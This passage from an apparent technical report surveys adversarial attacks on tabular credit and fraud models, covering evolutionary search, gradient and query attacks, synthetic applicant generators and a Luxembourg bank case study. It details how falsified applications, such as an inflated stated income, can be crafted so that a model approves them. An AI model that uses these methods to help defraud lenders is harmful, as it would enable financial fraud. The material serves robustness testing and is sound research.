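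Simonetto and colleagues also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. Without repair after each step, all five networks still flagged a larger share of defaulted loans. On TabNet, for instance, the share rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Repair made almost no difference on data about phishing links or intensive-care patients. It probably matters more for lending data because it acts only on equations in which one feature stands alone on the left, and lending data contain several of these, including the instalment formula.

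Gradient search works poorly when many rules overlap. On network traffic data with 360 rules, CAPGD failed to flip any decisions on any of the five models. Simonetto and colleagues then kept only the 324 rules of one type and varied how many applied. Under attack, TabNet caught 95.3% of the malicious traffic with all 324 rules, 84.5% with half of them and 43.0% with a tenth. The same attack could fail on a fraud model with hundreds of linked totals and averages because the search is difficult, and a tester who ran only that attack would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

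### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of records, discards the worse ones, and makes new records by mixing and altering the rest. It uses the model's scores but not its gradient, so it also works on random forests, which average many decision trees. Ghamizi and colleagues built the Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack (CoEvA2) because the Luxembourg bank's model is a forest of this kind. For each seed record, it proceeds as follows:

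1. Make 40 copies of the seed and give their mutable features random values, within each feature's bounds and permitted categories.
2. Compute each record's fitness, a number that should be as low as possible.
3. Compare the records two at a time and keep the fitter of each pair, which leaves 20.
4. Let random pairs of survivors produce two offspring each (crossover), which brings the population back to 40. Parents with incomes of 45,000 and 65,000 might produce offspring with 48,000 and 62,000.
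5. Change each mutable feature of the offspring at random with a probability of 1 in 16, so that on average one feature per offspring changes (mutation).
6. Go back to step 2, and after 10,000 generations return the surviving records that obey the constraints.

The fitness adds four objectives. For a loan, it can take the form

fitness(x) = 2p(x) + ‖x − x0‖ + 100/amount + 1000v(x)

where v(x) is the average penalty for broken rules. The weights reflect the bank's priorities. An impossible record is worthless, hence the 1000. A larger overdraft is what a fraudster is after, hence the 100 on a term that shrinks as the amount grows. Ghamizi and colleagues gave the decision more weight than the distance because they wanted distance only to rank records that already succeed.

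The search allows impossible records as intermediate steps, because a record with a low default probability and a slightly wrong instalment may be one mutation away from a feasible record that flips the decision.

The toy applicant shows how the weights work out. Take the same scaling as before, with two rules (the instalment formula and the permitted terms) and the amount in currency units:

| Record | 2p | Distance | 100/amount | 1000v | Fitness | Decision |
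|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60,000 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.500 | Approve |
| Seed, unchanged | 0.536 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.541 | Reject |
| Term 60 months | 0.396 | 1.006 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.407 | Approve |
| Instalment 450 only | 0.399 | 0.107 | 0.005 | 53.6 | 54.1 | Approve |

The impossible record correctly ranks last by a wide margin, but the unchanged seed, which the model rejects, ranks above the 60-month loan, which it approves. The fitness includes the default probability but not the decision, so there is no bonus for crossing the threshold, and a large distance can outweigh a lower default probability. The effect of each weight also depends on the units. The amount contributes 0.005 when measured in currency, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the same weight would make it the largest term for every possible record. Ghamizi and colleagues scaled this term and used the bank's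 experience to set the weights. They report that a systematic search for better weights brought only limited gains, so misrankings of this kind may have mattered little in their system.

CoEvA2 is slow. It scores about 200,000 new records for every seed, and 4,000 seeds took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes each. This is practical for a bank testing a copy of its own model, but not for an outsider, who would have to submit about 200,000 overdraft requests per seed.

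Its successor, MoEvA2, treats the objectives separately instead of combining them in a weighted sum. One record beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The records that no other record beats form the Pareto front. In the toy example, the objectives are default probability, distance and constraint violation. If the seed and the 60-month loan were the only two records, both would be on the front, because the seed has the smaller distance and the 60-month loan has the lower p. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* allows MoEvA2 100 generations on Lending Club data and 1,000 on the network traffic, where shorter runs achieved little.

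When the objectives are kept separate, the whole population can end up on the Pareto front, where no record beats another. The algorithm then has to discard some of these records, and a feasible flip may be among them. Simonetto and colleagues saw this on one Lending Club network, where MoEvA2's success peaked at 100 generations and then declined. A population ten times as large prevented the decline but took 3.4 times as long to run. A tester could also save every feasible flip as it appears.

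### The cheap attack first

CAPGD takes seconds and MoEvA2 takes minutes, and each finds flips that the other misses. Simonetto and colleagues compared these two attacks and a graph search across all their datasets and networks, and counted 477 seeds that only CAPGD flipped and 953 that only MoEvA2 flipped. Their Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) therefore runs CAPGD on every seed, checks each result against the rules and the budget, and passes only the seeds that fail to MoEvA2.

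On the Lending Club loans, the percentages of defaulted loans that each network still flagged were:

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Share of flagged loans CAA flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 89% |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100% |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 96% |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 19% |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 99% |

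CAPGD ran for 1 to 5 seconds on these networks, MoEvA2 for 49 to 124, and CAA for 10 to 83. CAA saves more time over MoEvA2 when CAPGD succeeds on more seeds, because fewer go on to the second stage. On RLN, CAPGD left almost nothing for that stage, and CAA was five times as fast as MoEvA2. On STG, most seeds went through both stages, and CAA saved only three seconds. On the network traffic data, where CAPGD never succeeded, CAA took slightly longer than MoEvA2 alone.

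These success rates depend on a generous limit of 0.5 in straight-line distance. On the toy scale, that limit would let the applicant raise a stated income from 40,000 to 140,000 but would rule out changing the term, because that change has a size of about 1. The percentages therefore measure how well the attacks search within a given distance, and they would differ if the limit were set in money.

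STG may also be less robust than it looks, even though more generations didn't help the attack. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the budget to 1.0, the share of loans that STG still flagged fell to 38.5%, but when they raised it to 5.0, the share went back up to 48.9%. Every record within a distance of 1.0 is also within 5.0, so CAA must have missed flips at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one. An attack's success rate is therefore only a lower limit on how often a model can fail, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust.

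### Searching under a cost limit

Kireev and colleagues designed an attack that measures changes by their cost rather than by distance. It treats the possible records as a network, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one feature. Each link is assigned the cost of making that change, and the attacker looks for an approved record whose total cost from the seed stays within a limit. The network is far too large to build in full, so the algorithm generates a record's neighbours only when it reaches that record. Continuous features, such as income, need a grid of permitted values. A coarse grid makes the search faster but can miss a cheaper flip between two grid points.

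At each record, the algorithm, named Universal Greedy, discards neighbours that exceed the limit and ranks the rest by

(fall in p) / (cost of the change)

The search moves to the neighbour with the highest value and repeats until the model approves. Suppose the toy applicant must spend 600 to support a false income of 50,000 or 1,000 to support one of 60,000, with a limit of 1,100. The 60-month term is excluded because its extra interest of 2,779 exceeds the limit. Stating 50,000 lowers p by 0.074 per 1,000 spent, and stating 60,000 lowers it by 0.071, so the search goes to 50,000 first. The model still rejects the applicant there, with p at 0.224. The search can then move to 60,000, which costs 1,000 measured from the seed, and the model approves.

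The algorithm needs only the score, so it works on logistic regression, neural networks and trees. Because it follows a single path, it could in principle miss a successful change that a broader search would find. Kireev and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 card transactions from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset, in which their attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each stage, instead of one, changed the success rate by no more than a percentage point. Averaged over three types of model, the attack succeeded on 45% of transactions with a cost limit of 10, 57% with a limit of 30, and 68% with no limit. Against TabNet, it found more flips than an adapted version of PGD, at a lower cost. Its costs were close to the minimum, which the team found with a slower search that explores records in order of cost.

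Kireev and colleagues chose those three features partly because they are independent of one another. Changing one feature at a time doesn't work when features depend on each other. In the toy table, no feasible record differs from the seed only in its loan amount, because the instalment has to change as well. A tester can leave the instalment out of the search and recompute it for each new record, but if a rule ties together several freely chosen features, the search would need steps that change them all at once.

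A related graph search did poorly when Simonetto and colleagues ran it on Lending Club, probably in large part because it can't handle rules between features. After 147 to 754 seconds, between 39% and 61% of the defaulted loans were still flagged. Even so, it flipped slightly more loans than CAA on STG, the most resistant network. The test measured changes by distance instead of money, so it didn't test graph search on the task it is designed for.

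### Solving a set of decision trees exactly

In a decision tree, a record passes through a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that has a value. A toy model might have two trees. The first gives 0.10 if r is below 0.15 and 0.30 otherwise. The second gives 0.12 if the income is at least 50,000 and 0.28 otherwise. The model averages the two values and rejects if the average is 0.20 or more.

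The toy applicant gets scores of 0.30 and 0.28, which average 0.29. Raising the income from 40,000 to 41,000 doesn't change the score, because the record stays in the same leaves. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the record. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* therefore leaves out CPGD and tests random forests only with MoEvA2.

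The splits themselves provide another way in. Each combination of leaves corresponds to a box in feature space, and every record in a box gets the same score. The toy trees have four boxes:

| r | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or more | below 50,000 | 0.29 | Reject |
| 0.15 or more | 50,000 or more | 0.21 | Reject |
| below 0.15 | below 50,000 | 0.19 | Approve |
| below 0.15 | 50,000 or more | 0.11 | Approve |

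The tester then finds the record nearest to the seed in each approved box and picks the closest of these. The applicant could get approved by stating an income just above 53,143 with the loan unchanged, or by asking for less than 15,054 with the true income.

A real model has too many boxes to list. The bank's forest has 500 trees of up to eight levels, so each tree can have up to 256 leaves, and the number of leaf combinations can have more than 1,200 digits, though most combinations are impossible because they require contradictory split outcomes. Kantchelian and colleagues proposed an attack that uses a general-purpose solver instead. For each split, a variable set to 0 or 1 shows which side the record is on. Constraints ensure that the record reaches exactly one leaf in each tree and that the combined score falls on the side the attacker wants. The problem can be written as a mixed-integer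 program, which also minimises the distance from the original record. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the attack as using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

If an exact solver finishes and reports that no solution exists, then no feasible change within the stated rules flips the decision. Gradient and evolutionary searches cannot establish this, however many times they fail.

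Domain constraints can be added to the solver as extra conditions, but in practice they make the problem much harder to solve. The trees alone depend only on which side of each split a feature falls on. A rule such as the instalment formula multiplies and divides the features' actual values, which a linear solver can only approximate. Every rule that links columns also stops the solver from setting those columns independently.

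Ghamizi and colleagues tried the attack on HELOC, a public set of home-equity credit applications. HELOC has half as many features as the bank's data, and each of its rules involves at most two features. After 20 hours, the attack had produced no valid records. This was one exploratory run, and another solver or formulation might do better, but the result suggests that exact solving is realistic mainly for small models with simple rules.

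Papernot and colleagues designed a cruder method for single trees. It changes features to flip one split after another until the tree's decision changes. Ghamizi and colleagues extended it to forests by applying it to tree after tree. The method is easy to run, but it doesn't account for links between features, and none of the records it produced for the bank met the constraints. Evolutionary search has done better. When Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA's search component directly on two tree models trained on Lending Club loans, the share of defaulted loans flagged fell from 64.3% to 22.3% for a random forest and from 68.3% to 9.1% for XGBoost, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

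### With only queries, or a surrogate

An attacker who can see scores but not the model's internals can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. Each step takes at least one query per feature. Like PGD, this method fails on tree-based models because a small change usually leaves the score unchanged.

The Square Attack, another method from image research, doesn't use slopes. It makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. On images, each change covers a square block of pixels. Neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, so a version for credit data would change a few randomly chosen mutable features, repair the record and then compare scores. The method suits any model that returns a score, including trees, because its changes can be large enough to cross a split.

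HopSkipJump needs only the model's decision. It starts from a record that the model already approves and works back towards the seed. Suppose the toy applicant knows that a stated income of 80,000 gets approval. Halving the gap to the true income of 40,000 gives 60,000, which the model approves, and halving it again gives 50,000, which it rejects. The search continues between those two incomes, and after six queries in total the applicant knows that the boundary lies between 58,750 and 59,375, or slightly below 58,750 if the lender's rounding differs.

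When several features can change, the attack then makes small random changes to that boundary record, checks which of the resulting records the model approves, and averages the results to get a direction in which approval becomes easier. It moves the record in that direction, searches back towards the seed, and repeats.

Both methods assume that values can vary smoothly, but an applicant can't be halfway between renting and owning a home, so a tester has to round and repair each query before submitting it. Both also need many queries. A lender's own testers can submit these without difficulty, but a lender could easily notice hundreds of nearly identical applications from an outsider.

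An attacker can send fewer queries to the scoring model by running the gradient attack on a surrogate neural network and submitting only the results. The altered records must still satisfy the constraints. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the bank's random forest this way, using PGD and another standard gradient method, neither method produced any valid records.

How well a surrogate works also depends on the attacker's data and knowledge of the domain constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the CAA work, sets out ten scenarios for testers. It defines five levels of access: full access to the model, queries only, and surrogates trained on all of the lender's training data, on part of it, or on separate data of the same kind. At each level, the attacker either knows the domain constraints or does not. By testing at several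 levels, a lender can see how much of a model's resistance comes from secrecy.

In the 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues altered inputs to flip the decisions of their five neural networks, then submitted those inputs to the tree models. On Lending Club, the random forest then flagged 5.3% of the defaulted loans, compared with 22.3% after the direct attack. XGBoost flagged 9.4%, about the same as after the direct attack. The transfer figures come from whichever of the five networks worked best, so they overstate the method's effectiveness for a real attacker, who would not know in advance which one to use. On the other three datasets, transfer was weaker than direct attack on both tree models. For credit data, though, the result means that a lender can't rely on its tree models' lack of a gradient for protection, because an attacker can use the gradient of a network trained on similar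 loans.

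## How are synthetic applicants generated to test a scoring model?

The attacks in the previous section all start from a seed record, so each result shows only whether one rejected applicant can get through. A tester can also generate applicants without a seed, to find out whether there are regions of feature space where the model approves absurd applicants.

The toy scorer approves the rejected applicant once their income reaches about 58,780, and a search for the smallest change in income that flips the decision stops there. It never reaches an applicant who states an income of 100 million, has one delinquency and asks for 20,000 at 1% a month. That record obeys every rule in the table, and the scorer approves it with p = 0.100. The lender would want to know about this approval, because such an income is more likely to be a typing error or a lie than the truth. But a record generated from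 scratch doesn't start from an existing applicant, so finding it does not show that any rejected applicant could produce it.

### Grids and random draws

The simplest generator is a grid, which lists every combination of a few chosen values. Hall (2019) used one in a public notebook to test an XGBoost model of credit-card default, with 23 features and data on 30,000 customers in Taiwan. Hall took one customer with a default probability of 0.595 and tried ten values for each of four features (two monthly repayment statuses and the two latest payments). The lowest of the 10,000 scores was 0.027, for a synthetic customer who paid 634,199 Taiwan dollars in one month on a card with a limit of 40,000. The same record had a repayment status of −2.2, although repayment statuses in the data are whole numbers from −2 to 8.

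A grid over all 23 features is impractical, since ten values for each would make 10^23 records, so applicants are drawn at random instead. Hall generated a million complete applicants, drawing each feature from a range somewhat wider than the real one, and then a second million with some values left blank. One applicant in the second set had a default probability of 0.001, although the only repayment status left in the record was nearly six months late. The test covered much less of the feature space than its size suggests. The million complete applicants all lie on a single line through the 23 dimensions, because the code restarts the random-number generator at the same point before it fills each column. A record that is 70% of the way up the range in one column is therefore 70% of the way up in all of them.

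Drawing each column independently would cover more of the space, but most of the records would be impossible. Suppose a tester draws the toy table's instalment in whole cents between 0 and 2,000, and the term in whole months from 1 to 60. At most one instalment in about 200,000 fits the loan, and only two of the 60 terms are offered, so at most about one record in six million satisfies both rules. The tester can avoid these impossible records by choosing the term from the permitted list and calculating the instalment. The records will still not reproduce patterns that aren't strict rules, such as a tendency for people with higher incomes to ask for larger loans.

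### Values borrowed from real records

Hashemi and Fathi (2020), researchers at Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada, made an early proposal for more realistic test records in *PermuteAttack*. They argued that adversarial examples belong in the ordinary validation of credit models as well as in security. Each of their test records is a counterfactual, a record close to a real one but for which the model makes a different decision. An evolutionary search generates these records by replacing feature values only with others from the same column of the training data, so it cannot produce a value that never occurs there, such as a repayment status of −2.2.

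On German Credit, the search flipped the decisions of a small random forest on all 400 test records and changed 2.35 of the 20 features on average. But ordinary values can form an unusual combination. A second model that Hashemi and Fathi trained to tell counterfactuals from real records missed only 12% of the counterfactuals.

Hashemi and Fathi then took replacement values only from training records that fell into the same broad bands on the other features. If several features had to change, the program used Gibbs sampling, a standard method that draws each value in turn given the rest, and cycled through the features five times. The second model now missed 49% of the counterfactuals. The method needs many similar records, and few of the 600 training records can have matched on nearly every feature. Hashemi and Fathi suggested generative models as a more accurate replacement.

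### Models that learn how features occur together

A generative model learns the joint distribution of the features, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. There are three main designs.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise u into a record, and the discriminator C estimates the probability that a record is real. Training adjusts C to raise, and G to lower, the value of

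E[log C(x)] + E[log(1 − C(G(u)))]

where x is a real record and E means the average. The generator improves only by producing records that the discriminator takes for real.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the record from the list. Training pushes the lists towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so a tester can draw a random list from that distribution and decode it into a new applicant. The designers of a diffusion model add noise to real records in small steps and train the model to remove it. The model then generates a new record by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

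All of these generators learn tendencies in the data, so they don't guarantee that a record obeys a rule. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested five generators, none of them a diffusion model. On Lending Club data, between 3.9% (for a VAE) and 100% (for WGAN, an older type of GAN) of generated records broke at least one rule. On HELOC, the range was 41.6% to 57.0%. These figures count only violations of linear inequalities, so they exclude the instalment formula, which a generated record would hardly ever satisfy to the cent.

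A tester could discard the invalid records, which removes little of the data if 3.9% are invalid but leaves nothing to test with if all of them are.

### How a constraint layer corrects a record

Stoian and colleagues correct the records instead, with a constraint layer placed after the generator. The layer works as follows:

1. The tester writes the rules as linear inequalities and puts the features in an order.
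2. The layer combines the rules to work out what each feature must satisfy given only the features before it.
3. For each generated record, the layer takes the features in order and computes the lowest and highest value the rules allow, given the values it has already settled.
4. It keeps a value that lies between these bounds and moves any other value to the nearest bound.

Suppose every applicant must have at least one open account and cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. The layer corrects total accounts first, then open accounts. If the generator produces 10 total and 12 open accounts, the layer keeps the 10 and lowers the 12 to 10. If it produces 0 and 0, the two rules together imply that the total must be at least 1, so the layer raises the total to 1 and then sets the open accounts to 1. Without this combined rule, the layer would leave the total at 0, and no number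 of open accounts would be valid.

The order affects the result. If open accounts came first, the layer would change 10 and 12 to 12 and 12. Stoian and colleagues choose the order so that the layer makes the smallest changes to the features that the generator imitates best.

The correction layer is proven to make every record satisfy the rules and to leave unchanged any record that already does. In tests, it added at most 0.27 seconds per 1,000 records. A tester can add the layer to a finished generator or, because gradients pass through it, include it during training.

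A synthetic record can obey the rules and still be unrealistic. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to separate real records from generated ones and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Even when the generators were trained with the layer in place, the classifiers averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 across the six datasets, depending on the generator.

The layer also can't express every rule. It can handle a sum, and *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post on this line of work, gives the example of total income as salary plus bonus plus other income. But the instalment formula is not linear in the rate and the term. If both are fixed, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the loan, such as 0.0332 times the loan at 1% a month over 36 months. A lender with few products could write one such rule per product,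 if the layer can handle "if" conditions. It would usually be easier to leave the instalment out of the generator and calculate it afterwards.

### Steering the generator towards wrong approvals

A constrained generator produces possible applicants, most of whom the model will judge sensibly. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, make it look for errors. They replace the random noise with a seed record, so that the generator learns to turn any seed into an altered version, and they train it to minimise

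L_gen − α·L_adv + β·L_pert

L_gen is the generator's usual loss, which for a GAN falls when the discriminator classifies the record as real. L_adv is the scoring model's error on the altered record, and its minus sign makes training increase that error. L_pert is the size of the change, and α and β set the relative weights of the three terms. In each round, the generator alters a seed, the constraint layer corrects the result, and the discriminator and the scoring model evaluate it. A lender looking only for wrong approvals would train on seeds that the scoring model correctly rejects.

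The search attacks start afresh for every seed, but a trained generator needs only one pass. On HELOC, training took under seven minutes even with the layer included, and generating the records took a few thousandths of a second. WGAN was the only one of four generators that succeeded consistently. Its success rates on HELOC, in percent, were:

| Network under test | Errors before attack | WGAN alone | Layer added afterwards | Layer used in training | MoEvA2 |
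|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 28 | 31 | 93 | 46 | 99 |
| VIME | 26 | 34 | 77 | 75 | 99 |
| TabTransformer | 28 | 33 | 73 | 95 | 100 |

Without the layer, the attack's success rate barely exceeded the models' ordinary error rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues could not explain why the layer sometimes worked better when added during training and sometimes when added afterwards. The evolutionary search MoEvA2 still found more flips on all three networks, so the generator's advantage is speed. The paper gives the limit on the size of a change as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, which makes the percentages hard to compare with other work.

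To train a generator this way, the tester also needs the scoring model's gradient. All three targets were neural networks, which provide one, but a tester with a tree model would have to train against a differentiable surrogate.

### Moving a record inside the model of normal data

A latent-space attack uses a VAE to alter a record. The encoder converts the record into a short list of numbers, which is a point in the latent space, where nearby points should decode to similar, plausible records. The attack moves that point, and the decoder converts the new point into a value for each feature. Researchers call such attacks "on-manifold" because they are meant to keep the altered record on the manifold, the part of feature space where real records lie.

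He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, compress each record to 8 or 16 numbers. The encoder turns the seed into a latent point h. The attack adds a change δ, which starts at zero, decodes h + δ into a full record and gives it to the scoring model. It then adjusts δ by gradient descent, for up to 300 rounds, to reduce

max(s_true − s_other, 0) + ‖δ‖²

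where s_true is the model's raw score for the record's true class and s_other is its highest score for any other class. The left-hand part reaches zero when the scores are level, at the point where the decision flips, and the right-hand part keeps the move short.

One of the six datasets, German Credit, concerns loans. Another, Adult, contains census records used to predict income. The table compares the attack with PGD applied directly to the features, and all figures are percentages. "In distribution" means the record flipped the decision and also passed a statistical test for outliers.

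| Dataset | Model | PGD, flipped | PGD, flipped and in distribution | Latent attack, flipped | Latent attack, flipped and in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Neural network | 89.5 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| German Credit | Soft decision tree | 95.4 | 32.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| German Credit | TabTransformer | 87.8 | 69.4 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.8 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 42.6 |
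| Adult | Soft decision tree | 81.8 | 17.4 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| Adult | TabTransformer | 76.6 | 13.4 | 29.0 | 26.4 |

On Adult, the latent attack flipped fewer decisions than PGD but produced about twice as many flips that passed the outlier test. On German Credit, it did worse than PGD on both measures. He et al. attribute this to the small dataset. Trained on only 1,000 loans, the VAE reconstructed 74% of the categorical values correctly before any attack began, compared with over 95% on the other datasets with categorical values. A bank with millions of records would probably get results closer to those on Adult, but this experiment can't confirm that for credit data.

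The outlier test favours the latent attack because it measures distance in the latent space of the same VAE, and the attack is designed to keep that distance small. The test may also be too lenient. The printed formula compares a distance with a cut-off meant for squared distances, so if the experiments followed it, a record could lie four or five times as far out as intended and still pass. An independent test would be better evidence, though it would not show whether such records get past a lender's own anomaly detector.

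The attack also doesn't hold immutable features fixed. The decoder rebuilds the whole record, so it may change the applicant's age or credit history along with the savings balance. The result resembles the seed but describes a different applicant. It can reveal a weak region of the model, but it can't show that the rejected person could be approved.

### The missing label

A real borrower eventually repays or defaults. An invented applicant does neither, so nobody can observe whether the model was wrong about one.

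A lack of true labels limits what a tester can measure. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool called AURORA and specifies whether several of its measures need true labels. Testers need them to measure accuracy on altered records. They can calculate the share of decisions that change without true labels, but this doesn't show whether the new decisions are right.

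The usual substitute is to give each altered record the label of its seed. This assumes that altering a record never changes its true class, which Hashemi and Fathi write as f*(g(x)) = f*(x), where f* gives the true class of a record x and g is the program that alters it. The assumption holds for the toy applicant's false income, because the real income stays at 40,000. It may well fail for the applicant who asks for 13,000 instead of 20,000.

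Hashemi and Fathi's own examples cast doubt on the assumption. In one, the model gives a customer a default probability of 0.63, and adding a guarantor lowers it to 0.47. They present such changes as advice on how a customer could qualify for the loan. If the advice is good, the guarantor makes the loan safer and the approval may be correct, so the same record can't also be used as proof that the model made a mistake.

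The seed's label can also be unreliable. Only funded loans have an observed outcome, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Even for a funded loan, the outcome depends partly on chance. If the toy applicant's score of 0.268 is an accurate probability of default, about 73 in 100 such borrowers would repay.

A synthetic applicant that isn't based on a real record has no observed outcome, so the tester has to assign its label. A tester might train a generator on defaulted loans only and label everything it produces as a default. Suppose 1,000 real borrowers have identical records and 50 of them default. The generator will sometimes produce that record because some defaulters have it. A model that gives the record a score of 0.05, matching the real default rate, and approves it is right, but the test would count every such approval as an error. *Insights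 on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an extreme case in which a GAN is trained with deliberately false class labels.

Expert review can help, depending on what the experts judge. In *One Step Ahead*, a study at the Dutch bank bunq, van der Werf (2021) generated synthetic transactions from real fraud cases and ranked them by how likely they were to fool the detection model. Eight fraud experts rated how important each feature was to their decisions, and the ranking penalised unusual values in the features they relied on. Their ratings helped select records but did not establish whether any particular record was fraud, because that label came from the cases the generator learned from. A model trained with the selected records caught more fraud, which suggests that the labels were right often enough to be useful.

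Experts are better able to judge fraud than default, because default hasn't happened yet when they review an application. A loan officer can tell that a reported income of 100 million is absurd for someone seeking a 20,000 loan, but not whether an ordinary applicant near the threshold will repay. A lender could check its reviewers' judgment by including old loans with known outcomes among the cases they review.

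### Relations that must hold whatever the label

A tester can check a model without labels by comparing its scores for two records, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. If the records are identical except that one has more delinquencies, that record must not get a lower p. If it does, at least one of the two scores is wrong, though nobody knows which. The same reasoning makes adversarial images convincing, since the model gives different names to two pictures of the same thing. The method works on any generated applicant that the tester can pair with another.

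The toy scorer passes this test for every possible record, since each extra delinquency adds 0.8 to z. Hall's model fails a similar test. When Hall set every test customer's latest repayment status to two months late, the average predicted default probability was 0.557. When Hall left the field blank, the average was 0.165, the same as for the best possible status. Deleting a bad entry should never improve a score, so this is a fault regardless of which customers later defaulted.

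Other relations require a decision to stay the same. Hashemi and Fathi changed only age, the combined field for personal status and sex, and foreign-worker status, and flipped 105 of 400 decisions. They treat this as a sign of possible discrimination that needs further study. The count does not separate the effects of the three features, and a lender may have grounds to consider age. But if changing sex alone flipped a decision, a tester could identify the fault without knowing who repaid.

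The relation being tested has to be true. Hall built one into the model for each of the 23 features, taking its direction from the feature's correlation with default. For late payments, the correlations run from 0.19 to 0.32 and the direction is obvious. For the latest bill, the correlation is only −0.02, but the model still had to treat a larger bill as never raising the risk. The model will always pass a test of that relation, even if larger bills do raise the risk. The test records also have to satisfy the domain constraints, so a tester checking that a larger loan never lowers p has to recompute the instalment.

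Relation tests also can't detect false inputs, because they only check whether scores are consistent. A sensible lender would require that a higher income never raise p, and the toy scorer meets this requirement. The applicant who falsely states an income of 60,000 gets approved because it does. A model can therefore satisfy every such relation and still be easy to exploit.

### Why the failure rate does not carry over to real applicants

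Suppose the labels were perfect. The share of generated applicants that the model wrongly approves would still depend on where the generator puts them. Say the model wrongly approves 2% of applicants in ordinary regions and 60% in one odd region, where only 0.1% of real applicants fall. The rate among real applicants is

0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 60% = 2.06%

A generator that puts half its applicants in the odd region would produce a figure of 31% for the same model. Adversarial training goes further by rewarding the generator for finding errors. The 95% success rate on HELOC measures how well the generator finds errors, not the share of home-equity applicants the model would wrongly approve.

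In principle, a tester can correct for this by weighting each generated record by how common it is among real applicants relative to generated ones, but this requires knowing both frequencies. He and colleagues note that GANs do not model density explicitly, and there are few real records to count in the regions that matter most. AURORA reduces the weight of altered records that lie too far from their seeds, but that distance does not measure how often such applicants occur.

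Past applicants are also a poor guide to future attackers. If fraudsters learned that the odd region was easy to exploit and came to submit 10% of all applications, all of them in that region, the rate would rise from 2.06% to 7.9% without any change to the model. A generated failure is therefore most useful as a starting point for investigation. The tester can check which real records lie nearest, search from rejected seeds for a feasible route into the region, and estimate what that route would cost. Rates on generated records can also help compare two versions of a model, if both score the same fixed set and the tester did not build that set by attacking only one of them.

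## How exploitable have tested credit and fraud models proved to be?

Published attacks on credit and fraud models have succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, sometimes against the same model. Much of the spread comes from what testers measured, because some counted every changed decision, some counted only changes that a real attacker could make, and very few measured money. Few tests have involved a working financial company. Three early ones, from 2020 and 2021, used a bank's own model, a bank's own transactions and a live fraud system, respectively. In most other work, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on public data.

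### An overdraft model at a Luxembourg bank

Ghamizi and colleagues attacked BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model in 2020, after it had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. An employee reviews the requests it rejects and may overrule the decision, but nobody reviews approvals before the bank pays out the money, and the bank learns only later whether the customer repays. The team therefore looked for requests that the model wrongly approved.

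The bank had trained the model on 275,000 requests, and it judged 80% of the other 125,000 correctly. The team ran three standard attacks on every request in this second group that the model had judged correctly:

| Attack | Decisions flipped | Flips that obeyed the constraints | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a surrogate | 17.3% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Papernot's tree attack | 74.9% | 0% | 10.64 |
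| Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on a surrogate | 80.0% | 0% | 0.37 |

The attacks flipped up to four in five decisions, but none could have happened in practice because every altered record broke a domain constraint. A tester who counted only flips would therefore have overstated the risk to the bank. Ghamizi and colleagues also adapted the tree attack to respect the constraints and ran it on 4,000 rejected requests. It flipped 25.9% of them and produced a record that satisfied the constraints for 0.2%, but never did both for the same request.

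Their evolutionary search, CoEvA2, did better. It started from the same 4,000 requests, a random sample of the 19,274 that the model had correctly rejected. It found an altered version that the model approved for 27.1% of them, and one that also obeyed the constraints for 17.2%. To count only approvals worth having for an attacker, the team then also required the overdraft to exceed 1,000 currency units, and the success rate fell to 8.45%, or about 340 requests.

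Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than thirteen thousand valid adversarial examples, or about 39 for each vulnerable request. Because the search keeps a population of 40, this total counts nearly the whole final generation of every successful search. An attacker needs only one record from each, so the total makes the problem look bigger than it is.

In the successful searches, the requested overdraft rose to the system's maximum within about 200 generations. When the team removed the reward for larger overdrafts, the search still found valid flips for 18.8% of the requests, but none involved an overdraft above 1,000. A tester who looked only for the smallest change would therefore have found many flips but no serious loss.

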